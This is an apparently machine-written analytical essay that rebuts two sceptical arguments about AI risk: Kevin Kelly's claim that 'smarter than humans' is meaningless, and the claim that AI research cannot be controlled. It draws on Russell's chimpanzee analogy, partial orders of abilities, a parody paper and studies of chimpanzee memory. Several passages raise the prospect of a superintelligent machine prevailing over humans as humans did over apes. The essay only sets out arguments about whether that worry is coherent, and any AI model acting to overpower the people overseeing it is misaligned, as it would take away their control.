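# Replies to the claims that superhuman AI is a meaningless idea and that AI research cannot be controlled

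## Two sceptical arguments and how analogies are used against them

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans at most practically important tasks. The worry that people might lose control of such a machine is nearly as old as the computer, and Alan Turing raised it in lectures in 1951. Roman Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists more than thirty objections to this worry, including some about timing, engineering, ethics and the motives of those who hold it.

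Most of these objections depend on facts about AI, but two popular ones hardly do. The incoherence argument is that "smarter than humans" has no meaning because intelligence has many dimensions. The uncontrollability argument is that discussing the risks of AI research is pointless because nobody can stop, slow or steer it. If either argument were sound, it would settle the question without anyone having to examine an AI system.

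Both claims are usually answered with analogies. Those who think superhuman AI is a meaningful idea reply that the argument against it would also make "smarter than a chimpanzee" meaningless, although human intelligence has plainly mattered to chimpanzees. Those who think AI research can be controlled cite biotechnology, where biologists and governments have restrained some lines of research.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the leading textbook on AI, presents both arguments and replies to them in chapter 6 of *Human Compatible* (2019). He sorts dismissals of AI risk into denial (the problem is not real), deflection (the problem is real but nobody should try to solve it) and quick fixes. He treats the claim that superhuman AI is a meaningless idea as denial, and the claim that AI research cannot be controlled as deflection.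 His shortened version for *IEEE Spectrum*, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), keeps the chimpanzee analogy but omits the passage on controlling research.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review: Human Compatible* (2020), called the chapter a highlight and credited Russell with "master-level competence at the proving too much technique". An argument proves too much when its reasoning would also establish something plainly false. Alexander gave both replies as examples of the technique. His praise is mostly fair, but he gives one name to two replies that work differently and can establish different things.

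### The premises

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, gave the incoherence argument its best-known form in an essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017): "Intelligence is not a single dimension, so 'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept." Spelled out, with the conclusion that critics of AI risk draw from it, the argument runs:

1. Intelligence consists of many abilities, and a mind can be strong in one and weak in another.
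2. No single scale combines these abilities into one ranking of minds.
3. To call one mind smarter than another is to place both on such a scale.
4. So "smarter than humans" has no meaning.
5. A phrase without meaning cannot describe a danger, so warnings about machines smarter than humans are empty.

Few people on either side dispute the first premise, that intelligence is not one-dimensional. Russell accepts it, and doubts that a linear scale of machine intelligence will ever be strictly accurate. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a response from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, pointed out that Kelly's sentence joins two claims with "so", and that a reader can accept the first and reject the second. Sympathetic readers did not always separate the two claims. John Naughton, in *Links for today* (2017), recommended the essay for arguing that the case for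 existential risk wrongly assumes intelligence to be one-dimensional. That is a milder complaint than Kelly's, because a case that rests on a mistaken assumption may be repairable, but a meaningless one is not.

The uncontrollability argument has no single author. Russell attributed it to nobody by name and described it as a common answer to warnings about advanced AI. Its premises are roughly these:

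1. Researchers pursue AI in many places, and the expected rewards are very large.
2. Nobody can control research of that kind.
3. Discussing a danger from research is useful only if somebody can control the research.
4. So discussing the risks of advanced AI is pointless.

The biotechnology reply is an objection to premise 2. Premise 3 can also be challenged, since engineers can discuss how a nuclear reactor might fail, and build a better one, without anyone restricting nuclear physics. Russell made this point too, and it doesn't depend on a precedent from biology. Anyone who thinks safety research could make advanced AI harmless has a reason to discuss the risks, whether or not AI research can be controlled.

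### Parity replies

A parity reply applies an argument's reasoning to another subject, where it leads to a false conclusion. For example, someone might claim that nobody can be an atheist because nobody can disprove the existence of God. By the same reasoning, nobody could disbelieve in Bigfoot, since nobody can disprove Bigfoot's existence either. The reply shows that this reasoning is bad but doesn't establish whether God exists.

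The chimpanzee reply works the same way. The incoherence argument needs a general rule, roughly that if intelligence has many dimensions and no common scale, then "X is smarter than Y" has no meaning for any two kinds of mind X and Y. Applied to machines and humans, the rule gives Kelly's conclusion, but it also implies that humans are not smarter than chimpanzees in any sense. Anyone who finds that implication absurd has to give up the rule or change it.

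In *By Parity of Reasoning* (1989), the philosophers John Woods and Brent Hudak analysed arguments by analogy in this way, as arguments about other arguments. On their account, someone who draws an analogy claims that two arguments share a deep structure, so either both are good or both are bad. For the chimpanzee reply to work as a parity reply, only the reasoning has to match, and chimpanzees do not otherwise have to resemble humans facing a superintelligence.

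Such a reply can defeat an argument without showing that its conclusion is false. A reader commenting on an earlier post by Alexander, *Proving Too Much* (2013), set out the logic in letters. Someone argues for B by offering A, which implies B. A critic shows that A also implies C, which is false, so A is false. B has lost that support but may still be true for some other reason. Here A is the general rule, and the flaw in Kelly's argument can be described in two ways: the argument is invalid as stated, because the conclusion does not follow from the many dimensions alone, or it is valid with the rule added as a premise, but the rule is false.

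A sceptic's boldest reply is to accept the odd consequence. *One Man's Modus Ponens* takes its title from a philosophers' saying that what one person takes as proof of a surprising conclusion, another takes as proof that a premise is false. A critic who offers an absurd consequence can therefore always meet someone who does not find it absurd. Kelly may be such a person. He wrote that science has no way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and he might well say the same of humans and chimpanzees. But the word "smarter" then stops mattering, because if humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, something else gave humans power over them, and people can worry about machines having that.

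Alternatively, a sceptic might amend the rule to make an exception for humans and chimpanzees, because humans lead by so much on so many abilities. But the amended rule also gives "smarter than humans" a meaning, since the phrase would be true of any machine with that kind of lead over people. Whether anyone will build such a machine is then a question of fact, and the incoherence argument has no bearing on it.

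Some replies do not rely on analogy. Princeton CITP noted that a machine need not be like a human mind, or unlimited, to count as superintelligent, since it "only needs to outperform us". This point is modest and sound. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), considered the related claim that intelligence is a collection of task-specific rules of thumb with no precise definition. They answered that a machine that had mastered those rules would clearly still be dangerous. Their answer shows that the lack of a definition is no reason to feel safe, but it goes too far, because the danger would also depend on what the machine was doing and who could stop it.

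### Precedent replies

A precedent reply responds to the claim that something cannot be done by citing a case in which somebody did it. Its logic is simpler than that of a parity reply. "Nobody can control research" is a universal claim, so one counterexample refutes it, and the counterexample does not have to resemble AI. If biologists once held back from a promising line of genetic research, the claim is false.

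The precedent must be a real case of control, though, which is harder to establish than it sounds. Scientists leave many experiments undone because they are dull, expensive or beyond their means. A line of research counts as a precedent only if some people wanted to pursue it and were able to, but rules or agreements held them back. It also matters how long the restraint lasted and how many people ignored it.

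An episode of restraint in the history of biology can refute the claim that nobody has ever controlled research. The sceptic can then retreat to a narrower claim, that nobody can control research *like AI research*, with its profits and many competitors. To use the same episode against this claim, the critic must argue that biology was like AI in the ways that made restraint possible. The counterexample then becomes an analogy, which the sceptic can challenge by pointing to any difference between the two fields. Much of the confusion about the biotechnology reply comes from this change in how the episode is used, since an episode that refutes the universal claim may still be weak evidence that governments will control AI.

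Alexander calls both replies "proving too much", which has some justification here. If a sceptic offers reasons why nobody can control AI research, such as scientific curiosity or competition between countries, a critic can check whether the same reasons would imply that some restrained field of biology could not have been controlled. If they would, the reasons prove too much, and the critic can make a parity reply by pointing to that false conclusion. If the sceptic asserts that AI research cannot be controlled without giving reasons, the biology precedent is only a counterexample.

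Neither form of reply shows that AI is dangerous or that anybody will control AI research. A person could accept both and still think that superintelligence is impossible, centuries away, or easy to make safe. Alexander saw the same limit in the book as a whole, which he reads as Russell's argument for a weak proposition, that if technology keeps advancing, AIs will at some point become smarter than humans, and maybe people should worry about it. Rebutting bad objections is enough to defend a "maybe", but any stronger claim needs evidence about AI.

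### Stopping, slowing and steering

"Nobody can control AI research" can mean at least three things, and the evidence bears on each differently.

The most cautious version of the claim is that nobody can stop AI research for good. *Why a research ban?*, a page on the campaigning website If Anyone Builds It, concedes part of this. It argues against further research into more powerful and efficient AI algorithms, but grants that no law can keep scientists from thinking. It supports a ban largely because a ban would gain time. If further breakthroughs let people train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, measures to prevent superintelligence would have to become more onerous and would fail sooner. No historical case could refute the cautious version, because a restraint that has held for fifty years may still fail later.

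A bolder version of the claim is that nobody can slow the research. This can be tested against past moratoriums, which are agreed temporary halts to a kind of research or use. If a moratorium delayed work that would otherwise have gone ahead, it refutes the claim, even if it lasted only a year. However, it is hard to know what would have happened without the moratorium.

The claim that nobody can steer AI research is even bolder. Steering means changing what researchers build or the conditions under which they build it, so it includes safety rules for laboratories and choices between designs. At a workshop in 2018, Russell described a way to steer the research without stopping it. If he knew that superintelligence would arrive within a decade, he would persuade developers to hold off on machines that choose their own actions in the world and instead build an "Oracle AI", a system that only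 answers questions. He thought they might agree because they would still have a product worth trillions of dollars.

The sceptic's conclusion that discussing the risks is pointless needs all three versions to be true. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if researchers used it to make the machines safer, and steering the research would be worthwhile even without a delay. Yet the reasons people find most persuasive tend to support only the cautious version. Russell thought a retreat from AI research was unlikely, because the lost benefits would be too great, and very difficult to bring about. That is a good reason to doubt a permanent halt, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a government could require tests before a company releases a model, because the company would keep most of the benefits.

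### Testing an analogy

Analogies have a poor reputation in debates about AI, and partly deserve it. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), Matthew Barnett complained that people constantly mistake analogies for arguments, and that analogies often give the false impression that there is a specific, credible model of AI behind them. He also saw a double standard among people who worry about AI, who are quick to find the flaws in "it's like Google Maps" but, he suspected, less rigorous in examining their own chimpanzee analogy.

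We can test an analogy by asking which features of the familiar case support its conclusion and whether AI shares them. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives this example: cigarettes may do more harm than good, and governments regulate them; AI may also do more harm than good, so governments should regulate AI. Cigarettes and AI need to be alike only in the ways relevant to the conclusion, so it doesn't matter that AI isn't smoked. A difference would matter if governments regulate cigarettes for a reason that doesn't apply to AI, for instance that doctors can measure the harm in individual smokers.

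On the sceptics' side, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng likened worry about superintelligence to worry about overpopulation on Mars. The Martian worry is silly because the problem is remote and nobody is trying to move billions of people there. Russell objected that the second reason does not apply to AI, because companies and governments are spending heavily to create ever more capable systems. He instead compared AI development to a plan to move humanity to Mars that gives no thought to what people will breathe.

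The same comparison can pass the test in one use and fail it in another. When the chimpanzee reply is used only to refute Kelly's rule, it depends on each side having many abilities and neither leading in all of them. Russell's example is short-term memory, in which chimpanzees probably beat people. Humans and machines also differ in this way, so the reply works. The prediction that machines will one day treat humans as humans have treated other apes depends instead on what gave humans their power, and on whether a machine would have it and use it that way. Barnett's doubt is a fair objection to the prediction but doesn't affect the refutation.

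When AI is compared with biology, the features that matter are those that made restraint work. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* lists several that the life sciences have: mandatory standards for reporting and tracking disease, well-known national and international bodies that receive the reports, and required laboratory procedures that largely work when people follow them, though people often don't. For AI, the post found no international law against developing dangerous systems. Such differences are strong reasons to doubt that AI will follow the path of biology, but some of them result from what governments have so far chosen to set up. Biology did not start out with reporting standards either. A difference that people could remove, such as a missing inspectorate, is weaker evidence that AI research cannot be controlled than one built into the technology, such as the ease of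 copying software.

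## The chimpanzee reply to the claim that "smarter than humans" means nothing

People who answer Kelly usually quote only his sentence about "smarter than humans", but he supports it over several pages in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog, The Technium. The essay is better than that sentence, and much of what he writes about animals and machines is true.

### No ladder of minds

Kelly first argues that technical people are misled by picturing intelligence as a line, like loudness in decibels, with a small animal near the quiet end and a genius near the loud end. Such a line is easy to extend to a machine far more intelligent than any person. Kelly compares it to the old ladder of being, which put every animal on a rung below humans. Evolution branches instead, and the cockroaches, ferns and humans alive today are all at the tips of branches that go back some three billion years,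 so none of them is more evolved than the others.

Kelly sees no ladder of intelligence either, so he thinks science cannot rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus. He admits that all animals might have the same amount of some general intelligence, but nobody has a measure that would show it. Zoologists have many measures for many types of thinking, and the animals differ a great deal on those.

Kelly's best example is the squirrel. He says a squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much less intelligent than people in most other ways. Machines also combine strengths with weaknesses. A calculator is far better than people at arithmetic, and a search engine stores every word on six billion web pages, yet nobody calls either one a superhuman mind, because people do so many other things better. Kelly expects this to continue.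 After 200 years of industry, machines as a class outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

A writer at The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society, was no great fan of Kelly's futurism but praised this essay for attacking "false reification", the habit of treating intelligence as one bounded thing. This habit misleads people. For example, they may expect a program that plays superhuman chess to command an army well because they assume both skills draw on the same intelligence.

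Kelly has since compared intelligence to water, which people thought was an element until chemists split it. For *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, he drafted a table of 49 cognitive elements with ChatGPT's help. He suggested that each species has its own mixture of these elements, with some animals ahead of humans on an element such as long-term memory. He may well be right that minds are mixtures, but we could still compare some of them, because one mixture can contain more of every ingredient than another.

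### Russell's two answers

Russell agrees with Kelly that some minds can't be ranked by intelligence. One person may have more spatial intelligence than another but less social intelligence, so there is no strict order of all humans, and Russell thinks this is even more true of machines. He calls it "quite meaningless" to compare the intelligence of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, with that of Google's search engine. But unlike Kelly, he thinks some pairs of minds can be ranked.

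Russell's first answer is that a machine could exceed humans on every relevant dimension of intelligence, and would then be smarter than a human even by Kelly's standards. Kelly writes that no one entity will do everything better than people do, but he could not make this prediction if the description of such a machine had no meaning.

Russell considers this assumption about the machine rather strong and unnecessary for refuting Kelly, so he adds an example about chimpanzees. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for recalling strings of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning "smarter than a chimpanzee" would also be meaningless. Russell calls this conclusion "cold comfort" to chimpanzees and other species that survive only because humans allow it, and to the species that humans have already wiped out.

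The word "probably" is needed because researchers disagree about what the memory experiments show. But the reply would still work if chimpanzees turned out to have worse memories than people, because Kelly's own example of the squirrel supports the same argument. If squirrels are better than humans at remembering acorns, and one such advantage is enough to rule out any overall comparison, then humans can't be called smarter than squirrels.

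Russell also has a way to compare minds that are good at different things. In *Human Compatible* he defines humans as intelligent "to the extent that our actions can be expected to achieve our objectives", and he defines machine intelligence in the same way. Memory, planning and language then count only insofar as they help achieve objectives. But because the definition measures each creature against its own objectives, a squirrel that reliably finds its acorns scores very well. The comparison is clearer when two parties want incompatible things. If farmers want to clear a forest that chimpanzees need, we can ask who usually gets their way and whether better planning helped. That question is narrower than who is smarter overall, but it is the one relevant to risk.

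### Dominance and partial orders

Kelly is right that no single line ranks all minds. In mathematical terms, minds lack a *total order*, a ranking that places any two items relative to each other. They can still have a *partial order*, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. One kind of partial order suits comparisons across many abilities.

Mind A *dominates* mind B if A is at least as good as B on every ability and better on at least one. We can check this by comparing them on each ability separately, without a common scale for all abilities. The relation is also consistent, because two minds can never dominate each other, and if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. But if A is better on one ability and B on another, neither dominates.

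An example with invented scores shows how much order can remain even then.

| | Memory | Planning | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Chimpanzee | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Machine A | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Machine B | 3 | 16 | 16 |

Machine A dominates both the human and the chimpanzee, so it is the machine in Russell's first answer. Neither the human nor the chimpanzee dominates the other, because the chimpanzee has a better memory but the human is better at everything else.

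Ranking those two requires deciding how much each ability counts. Let *w* be the weight on memory, between 0 and 1, and let planning and language share the remaining 1 − *w*. The human's total is 5*w* + 9(1 − *w*), or 9 − 4*w*. The chimpanzee's is 7*w* + 2(1 − *w*), or 2 + 5*w*. The human's total is higher whenever *w* is below 7/9, or about 78 percent. The chimpanzee ranks higher only if memory counts more than three and a half times as much as planning and language combined. People can disagree widely about the weights and still agree on which of the two ranks higher.

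Machine B is worse than the human at memory, so it does not dominate. The human leads it by 2 points on memory and trails it by 7 on the other abilities, and the chimpanzee leads and trails the human by the same amounts, so the threshold is again 7/9. Machine B is smarter than the human in the same sense that the human is smarter than the chimpanzee, so Russell did not need a machine that is better at everything.

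The same mathematics explains what is persuasive in Kelly's case. Suppose that abilities were unrelated, so that being good at one didn't predict being good at another, and that two minds never tied. With three abilities, the chance that one of two randomly chosen minds dominates the other would be one in four. With ten, it would be one in 512, so dominance would be very rare. We would have to measure whether abilities really are unrelated, because the number of dimensions does not settle it.

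### Who chooses the abilities and the weights?

A sceptic can object that the example works only because somebody picked three abilities and gave them tidy scores. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), makes the best recent case of this kind. They ask the reader to imagine a list of all types of task, a weight for each, and a formula that turns a system's results into a single intelligence score, such as 3.56. Another formula, about equally plausible, would give a very different score, and nothing in nature favours one formula over the other.

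This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a number, and it goes beyond the choice of weights, because the scores in the table have no natural units. If someone marked memory out of 100 instead of 10, the human would score 50 and the chimpanzee 70, and the threshold for *w* would fall from 7/9 to 7/27, though neither animal had changed. A statement such as "memory deserves less than 78 percent of the weight" therefore means nothing until somebody fixes the units. Dominance avoids this problem because Machine A is ahead of the human on all three abilities whatever the units.

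The list of abilities is also open to dispute. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that humans cannot detect electrical fields in water, or hover in place while dodging softballs. A sceptic who is free to add such abilities can always find one that a given machine lacks, and so deny that any machine dominates a human. But the sceptic could deny in the same way that any creature dominates any other, and few of the added abilities would matter to somebody worried about losing control of a machine. This is why Russell wrote of *relevant* dimensions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that it is anthropocentric to favour the tasks and environments that humans favour. That is a fair objection to a universal theory of intelligence, but a much weaker one when the question is what might happen to humans, who live in those environments and need to succeed at those tasks.

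Chilson and Schwitzgebel also compare machines with people without settling on any weights. They define general intelligence as the capacity to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and they accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower in their abilities than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". By their definition, these systems therefore have less general intelligence than people. The comparison works without weights because the reasonable measures agree, and the same method could one day show that a machine has more general intelligence than a person.

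The measures are more likely to agree under older definitions of superintelligence, which require a machine to beat humans at nearly everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. They also quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 definition requires a mind to greatly exceed humans in "virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" allows a few exceptions, and "of interest" excludes trivial abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that anyone will build such a system, and expect machines that combine superhuman strengths with odd weaknesses. They may be right about what engineers will build, but Kelly's claim was about what the words mean.

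In *Complementary Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Julian Togelius argues against a single scale of intelligence by treating each kind as a vector, an arrow with a direction as well as a length. Language models, older planning programs and human minds point in different directions, and going further in one direction may not get a machine far in another. Togelius's answer to the question of when AI will surpass human intelligence is that "it did so long time ago, many times, and it never will". Machines passed people long ago at calculation, planning and factual recall, but no machine is likely to have exactly the human vector.

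The geometry does not support the "never", because a machine can surpass people without pointing in the same direction. In the invented example, the human's arrow is about 13.7 units long. Machine B's arrow points elsewhere because its balance of abilities is different, but it still reaches about 22.2 units when measured along the human's direction. A different direction would keep a machine behind people only if very little of the machine's ability counted towards the things people do. That is true of calculators, but Togelius has not proved that it is true of machines in general. He also writes that people don't want an AI that has all their capabilities and is better at every one, because they want to matter and don't want to be replaced. He evidently has a clear idea of what surpassing humans would mean, since he advises researchers not to aim for it.

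### The case against supersized machines

Scott Alexander's only complaint about Russell's chapter, in his *Book Review*, was that it did not mention *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017). This April Fools' paper offers seven proofs that no machine will ever be larger than a human. Most of them copy familiar arguments against superhuman AI, with "large" in place of "intelligent". The paper parodies an argument that was already in circulation. Kelly was not its target, since it is dated 1 April 2017, a few weeks before his essay.

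The second proof is nearly the same as Kelly's argument. Its premise is that people who warn of supersized machines imagine a machine crossing the threshold of "human-level largeness" but never define it. The term could mean the height, volume or weight of an average human, or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. There are infinitely many ways to measure largeness. Its conclusion is that any future machine will "surely" be larger than humans on some measures and smaller on others, just as machines are today. A footnote gives lamp posts as an example of existing systems that appear to exceed human size in "narrow dimensions", much as Kelly uses the calculator in his essay.

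It is a mistake to conclude that the reasonable measures of something disagree just because endless measures are possible. A cargo ship is larger than a person in height, volume, weight and every other measure that anyone would use for size. The ship comes out smaller on some contrived formulas, such as height divided by length, but nobody would accept those as measures of size. Kelly makes a similar mistake when he says that nobody can measure whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747, and expects the same trouble with smartness. Complexity may be a hard case, but size also has several dimensions, and everyone knows that the 747 is bigger.

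In the fifth proof, Garfinkel and colleagues argue that no machine could ever be larger than that same machine plus a human, so it is senseless to imagine larger-than-human machines, and researchers should instead work on ways to attach machines to people, such as stilts. They are mocking the comforting idea that a person with an AI will always outdo the AI alone. A ship weighs more with a sailor on board, but that doesn't show whether the ship weighs more than the sailor. With intelligence, adding a person can even make performance worse. If a chess player sometimes overrules a much stronger program, the pair will play worse than the program would alone. Kelly hopes that alien minds will work with people on problems that neither could solve alone. They might, but a good partnership today is no evidence about what the machine could do without a person.

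The parody is an imperfect analogy because size is far easier to measure than intelligence. Anyone can measure height with a tape or weight with a scale, in units that everyone accepts, but there is no agreed list of mental abilities, and many of them have no agreed test. Measures of size also tend to increase together. Doubling every length of an object multiplies its surface area by four and its volume by eight, so things that are very large on one measure are usually large on the others, whereas no such law connects memory with planning.

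Despite these differences, the inference that Garfinkel and colleagues mocked is still unsound. If having many dimensions made a comparison meaningless, comparisons of size would be meaningless too, and they aren't. But a sceptic may fairly say that the joke is funny only because we already know how to tell that a ship is bigger than a sailor. For minds, somebody has to compare abilities and check how far the results depend on the choice of tests, and the parody gives no reason to expect answers as clear as those for ships.

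### Felten and the center fielders

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, made the same logical point against Kelly with a plainer example. In a post for Princeton CITP, he observes that playing center field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major league center fielder is vastly better at the position than Felten because each is far better at all of these skills. So "better at center field" has a meaning even though the position takes many skills.

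Felten's example is easy to follow because one side is better at everything, but this also limits what it covers. He would have had a harder time comparing two professionals, one of whom throws better while the other hits better. Teams make that choice all the time, however, because they care about winning games and can estimate how much each skill contributes. When neither player is better at everything, the purpose of the comparison determines how much weight each skill gets.

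The first reader to comment on the post mostly agreed with Felten but asked whether the example begged the question. People mostly know which skills make up center fielding and can compare a professional with Felten quite objectively, but the reader questioned whether they understand intelligence equally well. The reader also suspected that "intelligence" might mean one thing in humans and another in machines, so that anyone who calls the machine superior has changed the standard of comparison.

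The worry about measurement is sound, and it applies to the supersized machines as well. The suspicion about two meanings is less troubling than it looks, because we can compare a person and a machine on a given task even if their minds work differently. If both try to find the flaw in a bridge design, we can see which one finds it. In the same way, a bird and an aeroplane fly by different means, but we can still ask which gets to Paris first.

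Felten predicted from his example that if machine intelligence remains multi-dimensional, machines will surpass people gradually, in more and more dimensions, with no single moment when it happens. This usefully corrects the picture of intelligence as a line with the human level marked on it. But machines could become dangerous to people before surpassing them in every dimension. Humans became a danger to chimpanzees without having to beat them at every mental task, and Machine B would pass the human under most weightings while still being worse at memory.

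### Different, but not above

Kelly's essay already contains his best rejoinder. He expects AI research to produce many hundreds of new kinds of mind, which will be "extra-human", meaning outside our experience but not necessarily above it. Engineers who wanted to fly took inspiration from birds, but they built something unlike anything in nature, a propeller bolted to a wide fixed wing. Kelly thinks artificial minds will be alien in the same way. When one of them solves a problem that people couldn't, people will want to call it smarter, but he prefers to call it different.

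If new minds have unfamiliar mixtures of strengths, success at one task is a poor guide to success at another, so anyone predicting danger has to assess each ability separately. The possibility of such mixtures also counts against the assumption that a machine must become like a human before it can become more capable than one.

The rejoinder is weak reassurance, though. In *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), Kelly writes that AIs can go beyond humans "just like whale intelligence is beyond humans". But whalers hunted several species of whale close to extinction, and whatever whales do better than people did not protect them. Humans are different from both whales and chimpanzees. Calling two minds different leaves open which would prevail if they wanted incompatible things, because that depends on which abilities decide such conflicts.

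An AI's difference from humans may even make it more dangerous. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily people will fail to appreciate what it is doing. They also warn against treating a bizarre mistake as proof that a system is weak, since a system can fail at something any child can do and still be extremely capable elsewhere. People who took comfort from such mistakes would be judging an alien mind by human patterns, which Kelly wants them to stop doing.

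Kelly himself has not kept to his view that comparisons are meaningless. In *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026), he divides intelligence into knowledge reasoning, a sense of the physical world, and continuous learning. He writes that language models already greatly exceed humans at knowledge reasoning but lack the other two, and that human workers keep their jobs because they can learn, "even if not as smart" as the machines. That phrase is a passing one, and he probably had book knowledge in mind. But throughout the article he compares humans with machines ability by ability, names the abilities in which people still lead, and considers what would happen if machines acquired them.

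His 2017 essay also ends more cautiously than the famous sentence suggests. Kelly admits that he could be wrong and that somebody might discover a universal metric for intelligence. He thinks some kind of AI singularity, or runaway growth in machine intelligence, is highly unlikely, but puts the chance at "greater than zero". He agrees with those who worry about superhuman AI that engineers should build friendly machines, though he compares the threat to an asteroid strike, which deserves some preparation but should not govern all other policy. Kelly could not give a probability for an event described by a meaningless phrase, so by the end he is disputing how likely the danger is. Garfinkel and colleagues address this too, in a footnote explaining that they set out to prove supersized machines impossible, rather than merely unlikely to arrive soon, because many people who worry about such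 machines already accept the weaker claim.

One of Kelly's other arguments does bear on the size of the danger. He rejects "thinkism", his name for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He points out that cells grow at their own pace, and that even physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's best would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. (Readers can understand "1,000 times smarter", although his essay calls such comparisons meaningless.) If he is right about thinkism, a machine could be far ahead of people in planning and language and still gain less power over the world than its scores would suggest. The chimpanzee reply does not answer this argument, because it shows only that the comparison has a meaning. How much a lead in intelligence is worth depends on what else a mind needs to act, and the history of humans and chimpanzees offers some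 evidence about that.

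## Chimpanzee and human abilities, and what gave humans control

Russell's statement that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people almost certainly comes from research on Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University. In 2007 the primatologists Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that he remembered briefly shown numerals better than university students did. The claim spread widely, but the comparison was unfair to the students.

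### Ayumu's memory for numerals

In the experiment, several numerals between 1 and 9 appeared at random places on a touchscreen. Inoue and Matsuzawa left them visible for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. The player then had to touch the squares in the order of the numbers underneath. A human eye takes about 210 milliseconds to move from the centre of its view to the edge, so at the shortest time people could not look at the numerals one by one.

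According to Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*, the students and the chimpanzee Ayumu both got about 80 percent of trials right when five numerals were shown for 650 milliseconds. At 210 milliseconds the students fell to about 40 percent, while Ayumu stayed near 80, and none of the nine people in the experiment came close to his score. But this famous result was about one animal, since his mother, Ai, who also knew the numerals, did no better than the people at that speed.

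Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, pointed out that Ayumu had practised the task for many sessions, but the people had not. They gave two people practice, and both matched his accuracy. A year later Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two students, who then beat him. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, give the students' accuracy as 90 percent and Ayumu's as 80 percent.

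These corrections spread more slowly than the videos of Ayumu. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Collins (2024) withdrew his 2012 blog post "Chimps 1, Humans 0". The studies that undermined it had already come out in 2009 and 2010.

Ayumu may still be ahead on longer strings. Matsuzawa later reported that Ayumu got about 80 percent right with eight numerals shown for 210 milliseconds. For *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan put a version of the task online as a game, and about 170 people played it. With five numerals, 66 players came within 5 percent of Ayumu's score, but the game was easier than his task because its numerals always ran from 1 to 5 without gaps. With nine numerals, only 75 of 2,347 attempts succeeded, and the best player got 18 percent right. Roberts and Quillinan concluded that chimpanzees are still better at the task. They may be right, but half of their players completed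 24 trials or fewer, and Ayumu had practised for years.

Researchers also disagree about what kind of memory the task measures. Read and colleagues think Ayumu may keep something like a snapshot of the screen rather than use working memory, the ability to hold several items in mind and do something with them. They estimate that a chimpanzee can hold about two items in working memory and an adult human about seven. Some of their evidence is good. In a game of matching hidden pairs of pictures, chimpanzees did slightly better than chance with two or three pairs and no better than chance with four, while people did well throughout. Other evidence is weaker. They write that Ayumu lost his skill when the numerals stayed up for 650 milliseconds, but in other accounts he scored about 80 percent at every display time. They also say that a quarter of the chimpanzees at Bossou, in Guinea, never learn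 to crack nuts because they cannot keep an anvil, a nut and a hammer in mind together. That could be right, but an animal can fail to learn a skill for many reasons.

One of the researchers behind a 2019 experiment gave a more generous view in The Conversation's *Chimpanzees’ working memory is remarkably similar to our own*. The chimpanzees had to collect food from a row of boxes without reopening an empty one. In the hardest version, with the boxes shuffled after each choice, one chimpanzee opened an average of 5.67 boxes before making a mistake, while seven-year-old children in an earlier study had managed 4. But Read and colleagues object that this chimpanzee was the only one of nine to reach the six-box stage, so the comparison set the best ape against the average child. The Ayumu experiment also favoured the chimpanzees, but because the people in it lacked practice.

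Russell's "probably" is too strong, because people with practice can equal or beat Ayumu on five numerals, and nobody has run a fair contest on eight or nine.

### If chimpanzees do not have the better memory

If chimpanzees turned out to be no better than people at any mental ability, the chimpanzee's memory score in the invented table would fall from 7 to 5 or less, and the human would dominate the chimpanzee. This would not help Kelly, because he could no longer object that the comparison depends on how much weight each ability gets, and he would have to admit that science can rank at least one pair of minds.

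However, the chimpanzee would then no longer illustrate Russell's point that one creature can be smarter than another without being better at everything. Anyone arguing that a machine with gaps in its abilities could still be dangerous would need another example, such as Kelly's squirrel, whose memory for acorns does not stop people from cutting down its trees.

Chimpanzees may also respond faster than people. For *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (2023), Muramatsu and Matsuzawa taught six chimpanzees, including Ayumu, to touch numerals up to 19 in order. In a version that required no memorization, the four chimpanzees they compared with people took about 700 milliseconds to make their first touch, while the people took about 1,000. Every chimpanzee was faster than every person. But as Muramatsu and Matsuzawa acknowledge, the chimpanzees had again used the apparatus almost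 daily for years, and the people were new to it.

### Can anyone rank animal minds?

Kelly wrote that there is no scientific evidence that animals can be ranked by intelligence on a single line. He is right about his list, which runs from a parrot to a blue whale, because nobody has given such different animals the same tests.

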